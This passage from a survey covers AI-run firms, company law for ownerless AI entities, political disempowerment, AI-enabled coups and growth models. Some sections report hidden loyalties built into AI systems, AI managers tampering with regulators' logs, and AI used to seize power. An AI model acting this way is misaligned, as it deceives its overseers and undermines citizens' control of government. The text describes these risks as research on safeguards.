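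The speed of ems also weakens the hope that they would leave human property alone. Caplan points out that if each generation of ems has only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing it, the chance per human year is about 40 per cent, which implies roughly a hundred em generations a year. Hanson does not dispute the arithmetic and says he offered a reasonable hope, not a guarantee.

Alexander worries that competition would go further than Hanson thinks and strip ems of leisure, love and eventually anything human. Hanson replies in *Alexander on Age of Em* that breaks and wandering thoughts help people work well. That is a fair point about brains that nobody can redesign, but it would not apply to a worker built from scratch.

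Hanson puts the chance of his exact scenario at well under one in a thousand. He expects the analysis to be useful in at least 30 per cent of futures that meet his key assumptions, and in at least 10 per cent of all futures. Anders Sandberg, who has worked on brain emulation, suggests in *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* that readers look for the smallest change in the assumptions that would transform the outcome. One such change has already happened, because nobody has emulated a human brain, yet AI that is not a copy of a brain does much skilled software work. Ems may never matter, but Sandberg thinks the core economic argument holds for any software worker, because owners can turn capital almost directly into labour.

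### Patel's fully automated firm

Dwarkesh Patel, in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), applies the method to AI descended from today's language models. Patel, a podcaster who developed the essay with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, is "25% sure" that it roughly describes how such firms would work. He thinks people focus too much on how clever each AI will be and too little on what AIs can do because they are digital.

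Patel starts with copying, which would let Google run a million copies of its best engineer or reproduce a whole team that works well together. Google could also replace its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The copies would have time to review every code change and answer every customer. Patel expects the principal-agent problem inside the company to disappear, because every manager would be the same mind.

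A central "mega-Sundar" could then keep sending out copies and absorbing what they learn through written summaries, shared internal representations or direct edits to the model. This would remove a major limit on human organisations, where the chief executive sees filtered reports and new staff need years to learn what their colleagues know.

With scaling, filling a role costs only the computing it uses, so a firm would spend most where decisions matter most. Patel thinks Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for its AI chief executive. Distilling makes smaller, specialised models from a large one. Patel expects these to differ mainly in their skills, because general knowledge takes up little room in a model.

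Patel takes the point about evolving from the essayist Gwern Branwen, who asks in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* why the best-run companies don't multiply and take over every industry. Evolution needs variation, selection and replication. Companies vary, and bankruptcy selects among them, but they cannot replicate, because a spin-off may inherit nothing of what made its parent good. A company made of software could copy itself exactly, so good management could spread as quickly as a good program does. But if every firm ran copies of the same best managers, companies would vary less, leaving little for the market to select on.

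If a firm could do any job by copying a worker, it might never need to buy from anyone else, and the first fully automated firm might absorb the whole economy. Patel thinks firms will grow much larger but doubts this outcome, again drawing on an argument of Gwern's. Managers steer by internal measures, such as the number of daily users, which give fast and detailed feedback but may be misleading. Profit and bankruptcy give slow and crude feedback, since a failed company learns almost nothing about which of its billions of decisions caused the failure. But a firm whose internal measures have gone wrong eventually loses money or goes bankrupt. Researchers at DeepMind trained game-playing agents in a similar way. The agents learned quickly from points scored during play, while a slower process kept the agents that won matches and replaced the rest.

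A firm that had absorbed all its rivals would no longer face this test. Patel mentions that a large firm might imitate evolution internally by giving more money to the departments that perform best. But head office would still have to decide what counts as performing well, and the market was supposed to check that judgement. Gwern's argument is a reason to expect a giant firm to go wrong eventually, but it does not show that such a firm could not form or that it would fail soon.

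Patel's case for larger firms also leaves out the other half of Coase's comparison, the cost of buying from outside, which AI could lower too.

Conflicts of interest would also return at the top of the firm. The AI managers would know everything about the business, while shareholders would know about as much as they do now, which Patel puts at "roughly nothing". Shareholders could hire AI auditors, but they would need some reason to trust the auditors.

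### A slower path to the automated corporation

Patel describes the finished firm but says little about how companies would get there. *Looking back from 2041*, a short imagined history of the automated corporation, describes a path on which people stay in charge for longer. It is explicitly not a prediction. Companies in the story automate one workflow after another and call on specialised AI for short tasks, rather than hiring artificial employees. By the early 2030s they are using AI to decide what to automate next. The first corporations with no human workers appear in 2032 and are mostly gimmicks. Automated management spreads quickly over the next few years, but many firms keep a human board and some human staff. Most manual jobs last until cheap general-purpose robots arrive in the late 2030s.

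In 2041 every country except two small ones still requires human directors, though many directors let AI do most of their work. Large conglomerates grow because they have the most data on good management, until regulators break them up. Regulators are more willing to do this than before because splitting an automated firm usually reduces its efficiency less. This may be because AI managers can be copied, so each half can keep the same ones.

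In the story, scandals in 2036 lead the United States and the European Union to make providers of management software liable for helping clients break the law. Small providers get round this by selling unscrupulous services to a few firms. They go bankrupt when a client is caught, but the bet is still worthwhile for their owners.

The main doubt about this path is its speed. One reader of the story commented that if AI speeds up its own development, gradual workflow automation might become popular and then obsolete almost immediately. The human boards in this path depend more on legislators than on technology, so they could survive fast progress, though perhaps only in name.

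### Companies without people in law

In the United States, a company with no human managers may already be legal. Bayern (2016) argues that the statutes on limited liability companies (LLCs), whose members write most of their own rules, appear to permit a company with no members. A founder could sign an operating agreement that binds the company to do whatever a program decides, and then withdraw. Legal scholars writing for Technical.ly note that some states already allow an LLC to have no members, for example when all of them have died. Even if a state required members, Bayern (2019) adds, the agreement could require thousands of them to act unanimously, which would leave them powerless. Other states generally respect the rules of a company's home state on its internal affairs, so one permissive state might be enough.

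Lynn LoPucki, in *Algorithmic Entities*, builds on Bayern's argument and finds the prospect of companies with no human controller alarming. LoPucki expects such companies to do best in crime, where the lack of a controller is an advantage, and doubts that states competing for company registrations would stop them. According to the American Law Institute, Bayern considers them less frightening and potentially useful.

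Delaware, where more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated, may soon test the idea. The Delaware House of Representatives' draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would create the "Artificial Intelligence Company", or AIC, managed by an AI agent. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) explains that the company would need no directors or employees, but would need one member, a person or another company, to put up its capital. A committee of state officials would admit companies to a supervised 30-month trial. Each AI would have built-in limits on its actions and would have to keep a detailed log, and no AIC could run a bank. Nobody has yet introduced the bill, and the legislature returns in January 2027.

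An AIC would have an owner, but the owner would seldom be liable. Suppose a member puts $100,000 into an AIC, which state officials accept as adequate, and its agent does $1 million of damage. The victims can claim the company's assets but must bear the rest of the loss, unless the member committed fraud, wilfully broke the law or failed to keep the company adequately funded. In Fortune (2026), Delaware's Secretary of State and the head of Norm Ai, a company that makes AI agents, argued that a legal form gives victims a defined party to pursue. Critics reply that victims already have a better one to pursue when humans run the company, because people fear prison and disgrace as well as fines. Fasken adds that an agent might tamper with the log that regulators rely on. It also notes that incorporation fees and taxes supply about a third of Delaware's revenue, which fits LoPucki's worry about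 competing states.

Argentina's government has gone further, at least in its publicity. President Javier Milei sent the Senate a bill in May 2026, and Mint's *Javier Milei's proposal of an AI-run company with no humans involved* describes a company that AI would own and run, with human shareholders optional. Lopušek, a Slovak blogger who compared the headlines with the clause, writes in *Sme pripravení na nové virtuálne entity v našich životoch?* that the bill still requires a human administrator and keeps directors liable.

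Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, imagines a program with no traceable owner that files tax returns for a fee and pays its own server bills. If nobody can tax its profits, it can undercut rivals who do pay tax, so ownerless programs would spread. Fagan would apply old property rules. The owner of an AI would also own the agents it creates, much as the owner of a cow owns its calf, if someone can trace them to the original. Otherwise, the first person to gain access and take control should become the owner, with a government bounty if the AI isn't worth capturing without one. The bounty works only if people can capture the program, which would be difficult if it were good at resisting them.

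### What follows from copying alone

Hanson and Patel both start from the premise that workers can be copied, but they predict different firms. Hanson's copies are loyal to their clan, which bargains with employers and lobbies governments, while Patel's are loyal to Google. Copying alone explains neither loyalty, because it reproduces whatever loyalties the original has. A firm that copies an employee with a hidden aim ends up with that aim in every job the copies fill, and the copies have good reason to trust one another. As a safeguard, Hanson proposes putting ems through simulations that they can't distinguish from real life. Patel's claim that the principal-agent problem would vanish inside the firm assumes that somebody has already solved alignment.

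The inference about training costs is much safer because it does not depend on the copies' goals. If training an expert costs $10 million, that is $1 million per worker for ten copies and $10 for a million. The fall in wages also depends on competition between suppliers. If a single developer owned the only good model, it could charge almost as much as the human workers it replaced had earned, and keep the gain from copying.

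Copying transfers everything a worker knows at that moment, including tacit knowledge, which people can use but can't write down. Afterwards the copies have different experiences, so what they know diverges. Hanson's main scenario leaves out merging minds, so his firms still need clans, teams and managers to coordinate. Patel's company, which acts as one mind, would need merging to work almost perfectly, and that is a much stronger assumption. The company would also need to know which lessons to keep. Even if a million copies report everything they did last year, the firm still won't know which decisions produced the profit, a difficulty Gwern describes. Some of a firm's knowledge is also held outside its workers. Patel points out that General Motors could copy the skills of Tesla's engineers and still lack the driving data that Tesla collected.

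Patel gives little attention to consumer demand, and a reader of his essay asked who would buy the products once AI had replaced the employees who used to buy them. Total spending need not collapse, because whatever a firm doesn't pay in wages goes to someone else, such as its shareholders or the owners of its computers. But those people may buy different things or invest most of the money, and a company that sells groceries to millions of households would suffer even in a booming economy. Hanson's ems earn wages and spend them on hardware, while his humans live on their investments. That works for people who own something when the change comes, and Hanson advises readers to diversify their assets away from wages.

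## Political theory on whether the state still needs its citizens

Several writers think governments treat citizens well in large part because they depend on them to pay taxes, do the country's work and serve in its army. On this view, if copies of AI workers replaced most employees, people would lose influence over their governments as well as their wages. Some other writers expect AI to leave governments too weak to govern, while others expect it to give governments much better advice than they get now.

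### The argument in steps

The historical sociologist Charles Tilly argued in 1990 that states became more responsive to their people partly because rulers needed so much from them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument to AI. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. A state needs money, workers and soldiers, and most states get them from their own citizens.
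2. Citizens can withhold these things or bargain over them, so governments have often found it worthwhile to educate people, extend the vote and respond to complaints.
3. AI could eventually do most of the work, generate most of the tax revenue and staff the army, the police and the civil service.
4. A government with such AI would lose less by ignoring its citizens, and could more easily stop them from resisting.
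5. The pressure to serve citizens would therefore weaken, even if elections and laws stayed formally the same.

A government that lives on income tax gains when its people become more productive, which gives it a reason to pay for schools. It also needs most people to pay willingly, because it cannot force everyone. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even autocracies have faced this pressure. South Korea and Taiwan invested in education and the rule of law under authoritarian governments, and both became democracies within about two generations.

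Soldiers and police can refuse orders, and a government that badly mistreats the groups they come from risks a coup or having nobody to defend it. AI forces would remove both restraints, and AI surveillance might let a government stop a protest before it began.

This could happen without anyone planning it. A ministry might adopt AI because it costs less than officials and takes no bribes, and an army might adopt it because a rival army has. Politicians might then ask AI which laws to pass and have it draft them, until few people could follow the law without AI's help. Kulveit and colleagues think crime and petty corruption could fall at the same time, which would leave many citizens with little to complain about as they lost influence. A country that held back to protect its citizens' influence might fall behind countries that didn't.

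Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, put more weight on the choices of people who already have power. They argue that governments and large companies invest in ordinary people because people earn them money or can threaten their position. For example, parents may always prefer a human teacher, but a government has less reason to fund schools if its tax revenue comes from AI companies and the firms that use their products, rather than from what the pupils will earn.

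The name "intelligence curse" comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to end up with worse government. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil eventually runs out, so even an oil-rich ruler has some reason to develop the rest of the economy. An oil state also needs people to run its ministries and its army, but a state with advanced AI might not.

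### What rentier states show

Oil-funded rentier states are the closest real cases. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway is the best-known exception. Its sovereign wealth fund, which invests the country's oil income, holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each resident. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden doubts that other countries can easily copy Norway, because it had been a stable democracy with a capable and fairly honest civil service for decades before it found oil.

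A reader on the forum LessWrong objected to the comparison of Norway and the Congo in *The Intelligence Curse*, saying the two countries differ in too many ways for it to prove anything about institutions. The objection is fair, and Masi and Ricciuti's finding is better evidence because it concerns how countries changed after a discovery.

Autocracies with similar oil wealth have also treated their people very differently. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog (2023) compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt.

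Oman's ruler did not need to tax his people but still spent heavily on them. If Eibl and Hertog are right, losing the power to revolt matters more for citizens than the state no longer needing their taxes. Drago and Laine therefore don't find Oman very reassuring. They think a ruler with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could detect and defeat nearly any uprising, and that a ruler who had made concessions under threat could later return to repression.

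Oil is an imperfect guide to AI. An oil field keeps much of its value if its owner does nothing, while an AI model loses value as soon as a rival builds a better or cheaper one. A government could tax whichever company was ahead, but its income would depend on keeping successful AI companies in the country. Rentier states show what can happen when a government stops needing its citizens' taxes, but they have always relied on human soldiers and officials, and nobody has seen what happens when a government stops needing its citizens' labour and obedience as well.

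### The narrow corridor

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) that liberty fails when the state is too weak as well as when it is too strong. They call the state Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes. A "despotic Leviathan" dominates society, as in China, while an "absent Leviathan" can't keep order or protect anyone's rights, as in Somalia. Liberty survives in a corridor between them, where the state is strong enough to enforce the law and society is organised enough to make the state obey it. Both have to keep growing stronger to match each other.

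Acemoglu and Robinson present this as history and do not plot any country's path. Songhori (2026), in *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, had four AI models score the power of the state and of society in twelve countries, from 0 to 10 for each decade. The scores placed Britain, France, the United States and India inside the corridor, and China and Iran on the despotic side. The largest changes came from upheavals that strengthened the state, such as China's revolution in 1949 and Chile's coup in 1973. The exercise illustrates the theory better than it tests it, because the models had probably been trained on both the history and the expert ratings that Songhori used as a check. Even so, their decade-to-decade changes in state power showed almost no correlation with those ratings, partly because the ratings measured only control of territory, which hardly changes in an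 established state.

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, think AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. By AGI they mean a system at least as good as the top tenth of skilled adults at a wide range of cognitive tasks. They see free societies as the product of particular circumstances, including technology. Industrial jobs, for example, helped democracy by making mass protest easier to organise and harder to suppress.

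AGI would push towards despotism by making society "legible", the political scientist James C. Scott's term for a society whose government can easily see and record what people do. AI could monitor every camera and transaction, so a government could punish offences it now overlooks. Many laws are tolerable only because officials don't enforce them fully. Bullock and colleagues give the example of Tesla, which had to recall a version of its self-driving software in 2022 because the cars rolled slowly through stop signs. Human drivers often do this at empty junctions, and police rarely stop them for it.

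The same technology could help people hide by designing complicated company structures or false identities, and billions of AI agents acting for their users might produce more activity than any regulator could follow. Organisations built around AI could also outperform government agencies and become people's preferred source of services and protection. Bullock and colleagues want governments to adopt AI while keeping people in charge of important decisions, and to protect citizens with technology that can analyse data without exposing it.

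*AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays for the Foundation for American Innovation by Samuel Hammond, one of Bullock's co-authors, argues in more detail that AI could weaken the state. Hammond applies Coase's reasoning about firms to governments, which also grow or shrink with the cost of monitoring people. In the nineteenth century, the US federal bureaucracy expanded as railways and the telegraph let politicians in Washington monitor distant officials. AI makes monitoring much cheaper, but constitutional rights limit how far a liberal government can use it. A court could not force a defendant to take a perfect lie-detector test, but an employer might secretly run one on a recorded conversation. Companies also adopt technology faster than ministries do. Hammond therefore expects liberal governments to weaken relative to the rest of society, and to be tempted into a totalitarian clampdown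 once they notice.

The Foundation for American Innovation series includes a timeline for a scenario in which the US government barely changes. In the early 2030s, AI-written lawsuits swamp the courts, tax revenue falls, and people begin to trust private AI inspectors more than public ones. Neighbourhoods later buy their own drones and camera networks. By the 2040s, countries have become police states, Gulf-style monarchies, failed states, or open societies with strong digital governments like Estonia's. The United States avoids outright failure only through a patchwork of self-governing cities.

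Hammond describes this as the default path and wants governments to avoid it by adopting AI themselves. To show how quickly it can happen, Hammond uses the example of New York's taxis, whose share of trips fell from about 90 per cent to 10 per cent in five years as people switched to apps such as Uber. But Uber still needs the city's permission to operate, so the regulator lost control of one industry's old form but kept its authority.

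Whether states become too strong or too weak depends heavily on who has the best AI. Drago and Laine expect a few companies and governments to control it, which favours despotism. Hammond expects powerful AI to spread widely, which favours disorder. Disorder could also lead to despotism, if it persuaded frightened citizens to accept a much stronger state.

### Advisers that everyone can trust

The researcher Carl Shulman is more hopeful about what AI could do for governments. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he argued that much bad policy comes from people not knowing, or not wanting to know, what will happen, and that AI advisers that forecast well could fix a lot of this if people had good reason to believe them. His main example is the COVID-19 pandemic, which did more than $10 trillion of damage.

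Before Covid-19, an AI adviser would have said that a pandemic of that size was likely enough to justify spending as much as $100 billion a year on prevention. When the first patients reached hospitals in Wuhan, AI advisers would have recommended that local officials report the outbreak. Officials who fear blame have a reason to play down bad news, but following a trusted adviser would give them a good excuse if the decision proved unpopular. Leaders in Beijing would have had their own forecast of the harm to the Communist Party if the virus spread.

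In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped others from testing for COVID-19 while its own test was delayed. An AI adviser could have shown the president the harm this would do and the votes it would lose him. Shulman thinks the government should have spent at least ten times as much on developing vaccines early. It could also have run trials that deliberately infected volunteers, which might have made vaccines available months sooner. The adviser would have named the committees likely to cause delays and suggested how to get past them. Later, an AI that conservatives had built for themselves would have told them that refusing vaccines was killing conservative voters.

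Sceptics doubt that social questions have answers that more intelligence could find. Shulman replies that some people already forecast politics and policy better than others, so skill makes a difference, and that AI would put far more effort into such forecasting. For example, the experts who understood vaccine development best were the ones who thought it could go much faster than before.

Another objection is that people won't trust an AI that contradicts them. Shulman thinks leaders would trust systems that their own allies had built or checked. Rival parties could each train a model only to predict events accurately, then examine its internal workings to find which claims it represents as true. If the left's and the right's models kept giving the same answer, that would be persuasive, just as it is persuasive that scientists of every religion agree on the age of the dinosaurs. Not everyone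 would have to be convinced, since 5 per cent of voters could swing an election.

An opposition party seeking power might ask its adviser how to make a crisis worse. Shulman answers that this tactic works only when voters blame the wrong people, and that voters with good advisers would do so less often. But some people would prefer an AI that flatters their beliefs, and a regime could use AI to make its population, and eventually its own leaders, more fanatical. Shulman suggests refusing to sell the most powerful models to regimes that want this, but has no full solution. Shulman's best guess is still that AI will greatly improve public understanding.

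The COVID-19 example works because the leaders stood to lose something when citizens died or lost their jobs. The American president wanted to be re-elected, and China's leaders wanted to protect the party's reputation. If a government no longer needed its citizens, an honest adviser might accurately tell it that it would lose very little by neglecting them. Advisers could still help citizens by warning them early that a leader was gathering too much power, provided people could act on the warning.

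### Soldiers and officials who always obey

A coup needs many people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. Shulman says democracies avoid coups mainly because each faction expects to do better by following the rules than by breaking them. The losers of an election expect the winners to treat them decently and give them another chance to win. The winners can't count on the army to help them stay in office. If AI ran the weapons and the ministries and always followed instructions, whoever instructed it could stay in power without persuading anyone.

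Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in the Forethought report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI that is openly loyal to one person. The head of an AI company could build hidden loyalties into systems that the government later relies on, and those systems might pass them on to the AI they help to build. A small group could also seize power if it alone had AI good enough to plan a coup, design weapons and break into computers. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers and governments write rules against AI helping with coups, that independent experts look for hidden loyalties, and that several parties have access to the most capable systems.

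Shulman wants military and police AI to refuse illegal orders, as the law already requires of human soldiers. The AI would also have to resist illegal attempts to change its rules, since a leader could otherwise have it reprogrammed after it refused. Changing the rules legally should take broad agreement, such as a supermajority. Rival parties should be able to inspect the systems together, as both main parties have seats on the US Federal Election Commission. Courts would have to rule on violations very quickly. Shulman also suggests holding elections more often if technology starts to advance ten or a hundred times faster, since a government could otherwise gain overwhelming power in a single term. That would be hard in the United States because it would probably take a constitutional amendment.

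An AI army that refuses illegal orders would sometimes have to choose between rival branches of government. Human armies did this in several Latin American crises, when the president and the congress each claimed to be in the right and the supreme court was divided. If the AI's judgement were bad, or its makers had secretly influenced it, this safeguard could itself produce a coup. Shulman therefore wants the parties to test the AI on many imagined crises beforehand and agree on how it should act in them.

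Some campaigners would prefer to keep AI out of such roles altogether. Shulman sees the case for this but thinks it would be very hard to sustain with thousands of robots for every person. A country that relied only on human forces would be close to disarming, unless its rivals did the same and their compliance could be verified.

### Paying for the state without wages

Even a government that wanted to go on serving its citizens would need a new source of money. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, explains why with a production function, a formula for how much an economy can produce. In the industrial age, output was

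A × F(K, L)

where A is technology, K is capital such as factories, and L is labour. Capital could keep growing but the number of workers grew slowly, so labour became scarce and wages rose. Korinek assumes that robots able to do any physical job arrive soon after AGI. Output is then

A × F(K, L + M)

where M is the work done by computers and robots. Since M is simply added to L, human wages are tied to what machines earn, as in Hanson's em economy, and firms can keep building machines.

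This could reduce tax revenue. Wages have made up about 60 per cent of US national income for over a century. Suppose that work still earns 60 per cent after AGI, but machines do nine times as much of it as people. Human wages would then fall to 6 per cent of national income. If a government taxes wages at 35 per cent and all other income at 25 per cent, its revenue would fall from 31 per cent of national income to about 26 per cent. It would have to tax other income at about 31 per cent to make up the difference.

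Supporting people who have lost their wages would cost much more. If the government also replaced half of their lost take-home pay, the tax rate on other income would have to be about 49 per cent. If the economy had doubled and the rest of public spending had stayed the same, a rate of about 23 per cent would be enough. With fast growth, a government could probably afford to support everyone, but it would have to collect the money from a few powerful companies instead of millions of employees.

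Taxing profits is difficult because companies can move them to low-tax countries, and in Hammond's story AI accountants make everyone's tax affairs too complicated to audit. A tax on compute, the processing power that AI runs on, would be easier to collect because data centres are large and hard to hide. But it would also discourage useful computing, and customers could buy from data centres abroad. Drago and Laine worry that a country with high taxes on its AI companies would fall behind its rivals, which suggests that countries would have to agree on rates.

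Public ownership would let the government share in profits without taxing them. Norway's fund, for example, holds about $300,000 per resident, so a 3 per cent annual return would be about $9,000 each. The government could spend the income on public services or pay it out in cash.

All these policies have a political drawback, which Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden. Citizens who live on state payments depend on the state, which no longer depends on them. Giving people shares would probably protect them better than an annual payment, because a government can cut a payment in one budget but would have to confiscate shares. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest using taxes on AI to subsidise human work in important sectors. That would keep people involved in running those sectors, although each subsidy would give someone a reason to evade its terms and use AI instead.

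Drago and Laine would conclude that the intelligence curse was taking hold if rich countries' revenue started to look like that of oil states. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average rich country, while oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. A government that taxed AI companies heavily to support its citizens would have the same revenue mix, though, so spending on schools and health, and the freedom to vote a government out, would be better signs.

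### Whether law, votes and property would survive

The weakest step in the central argument is the inference that citizens who lose economic leverage will also lose their rights. The Soviet Union gave its people few political rights although it needed their labour and military service as much as any state, while Norway is among the most democratic countries despite needing its people's taxes less than most. Dependence on citizens must therefore be only one of several influences on their rights, and nobody has measured how large it is.

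Rich democracies also spend heavily on people who have stopped working. Pensioners keep their votes, their property and their access to the courts, and governments are often afraid to offend them. But most pensioners have working relatives, and the officials and soldiers who uphold their rights expect to retire one day too. A society in which nearly everyone lived like a pensioner and machines enforced people's rights would be new.

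Drago and Laine argue that although culture and institutions change slowly, incentives outweigh them in the long run. They cite the historian Ian Morris, who found that nearly all farming societies became more hierarchical and patriarchal than the foragers before them, and that industry then favoured educated and freer citizens. These changes usually took generations or centuries. Laws and habits might hold for decades after incentives change, giving people time to adapt them, but a rapid change could break them sooner, as a coup does.

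The LessWrong reader who doubted the Norway comparison also questioned the timing. The story seems to require AI that can do every job but is not itself dangerous, and progress may not pause at that point. If AI soon became much more capable than people, the more urgent question would be whether any government could control it.

Elections give citizens influence that doesn't depend on their economic value, but votes restrain politicians only if voters can judge what politicians do. *The Division of Understanding* (Bonomi, 2026) models how people's jobs teach them to understand policy. A customs inspector knows the inspection rules well, but a port manager also understands how inspections, berths and railways fit together, and so can better judge a plan to expand the port. If AI takes over narrow specialist tasks, more people move into coordinating jobs and voters understand complicated policies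 better. If AI takes over coordination, voters understand those policies less well, and firms may choose to automate coordination even when automating specialist tasks would be better for society. Surveys in Europe show that people know more about policies related to their work, though this doesn't prove that the work taught them. The model assumes that people still have jobs. If nearly everyone stopped working, they would have to learn about policy some other way, perhaps from advisers of the kind Shulman describes.

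Property might last longer than wages. The largest owners of AI companies would want courts that protect shares, and would be alarmed if a government seized small investors' holdings. But property has not always preserved influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which was rich when the Industrial Revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. Governments can also reduce what people own through taxes or changes in company law that mainly hurt small shareholders, and large owners might welcome some of these measures.

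These rights all depend on someone enforcing them. At present, judges, police officers and soldiers do so, partly because they are citizens themselves. If AI took over their work, citizens' rights would depend on the AI's instructions and on who could change those instructions. This could be worse, but it could also be better, since a well-designed AI police force might protect an unpopular minority more reliably than human officers often have. Citizens can still strike, withhold taxes and refuse to serve, so they have more power now to insist on instructions that protect their rights than they would have after AI had replaced them.

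## Growth models and the balance between countries

Governments that relied on AI for labour and revenue might need their citizens less, but they would still have to deal with each other. Their relative power would depend partly on how fast their economies grew, and economists disagree widely about how fast that would be. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several published forecasts. At the low end, an estimate by Acemoglu implies that AI will add about 0.12 percentage points a year to growth for ten years. At the high end, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks growth could reach 30 per cent a year by the end of the decade.

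Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* treats 30 per cent a year as the threshold for "explosive" growth. Output per person in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1900, which doubles it every 35 years. At 30 per cent, output doubles in less than three years.

### Machines that build machines

The case for explosive growth starts from the fact that an economy can build machines much faster than it can raise people. Today, a company that doubles its machinery without hiring anyone gets much less than twice the output, because the new machines need operators. If machines did all the work, twice as many machines would produce twice as much, and part of the extra output could pay for more machines.

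Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the literature that they revised in September 2025, write the extreme case as

Y = A × K + B × L

where Y is output, K is the stock of machines (including computers running AI), L is the number of workers, and A and B are what each machine and each worker produces in a year. If the economy invests a share s of its output, and a share d of its machines wears out each year, the stock of machines grows at the rate

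s × A − d

Output soon grows at nearly the same rate, because machines come to produce almost all of it.

This does not automatically make growth explosive. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, assume that the US economy invests 20 per cent of its output, loses 5 per cent of its capital to wear each year, and needs $2.50 of capital to produce $1 of output a year, so A is 0.4. The formula then gives growth of only 3 per cent a year. With investment at 40 per cent and machines that produced 90 cents a year for each dollar they cost, growth would be 31 per cent. Explosive growth would therefore require machines that not only work without people but also produce much more for their cost than today's capital. If the machines also kept improving, growth would speed up every year.

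Natural resources would slow this down, though perhaps not by much. In one version of Trammell and Korinek's model, long-run growth equals the rate of technological progress divided by the share of income going to owners of natural resources. That share is now below 5 per cent. If it stayed at 5 per cent and technology improved by 1.5 per cent a year, output would grow by 30 per cent a year, compared with 7.5 per cent if the share were 20 per cent. The current share comes from a slow-growing economy, and Trammell and Korinek accept that it could rise if people did not find ways to use resources more efficiently.

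AI could also speed up growth by doing research, but the effect is less certain if people are still needed to produce everything else. Trammell and Korinek use an estimate that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 26 per cent. A doubling would then raise output by 26 per cent and pay for 26 per cent more AI research, which would raise productivity by another 8 per cent, and the gains would keep shrinking towards nothing. Software seems to be different, as estimates suggest that doubling research effort there more than doubles efficiency, so each round of gains would be larger than the one before.

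In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin, Korinek and colleagues (2026) model several sectors whose research helps the others. Growth explodes in their model if these feedback loops outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, explosive growth requires each dollar spent on running AI to eventually return more than a dollar of output.

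These models usually assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this is implausible for very large numbers of researchers, because they need separate useful things to do and someone has to combine their results. A million AI chemists, for example, would not be useful if they were all waiting for the same experiment. The essay still concludes that automated research would probably cause a technological explosion.

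### Weak links and physical limits

Jones and Tonetti think growth will accelerate slowly because production depends on its weakest link. A hospital with unlimited free diagnoses but the same number of nurses can't treat many more patients. In their model, if a group of tasks accounts for a share q of the economy's costs and AI starts doing those tasks in unlimited amounts, total output is multiplied by

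(1/(1 − q))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. Software is about 2 per cent of the US economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1 per cent. Unlimited free cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy, would raise it by less than 20 per cent. The second result is sensitive to σ: at 0.5 the gain is 50 per cent, and at 0.75 output more than triples.

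They then simulate an economy in which AI gradually takes over more tasks, including research. In the first version, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have across American business since 1950. Growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than it would have been without the acceleration. In the second version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth then approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. Infinite income is impossible, so at that point the model no longer describes a real economy.

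If people always have to do 3 per cent of tasks, growth in both versions eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. But in the first version, the paths towards full automation and permanent bottlenecks look the same for 75 years, so growth statistics would be little help in telling which path the economy was on.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones assumes. The evidence so far supports each side for different kinds of work. The cost of running an AI model of a given ability has fallen far faster than in either simulation, but machines have improved much more slowly at tasks such as nursing or rewiring a house. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will not speed up much until AI has taken over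 the vast majority of such tasks. Trammell and Korinek would expect explosive growth once machines could do them all, so the dispute is mostly about how long the last ones will take to automate.

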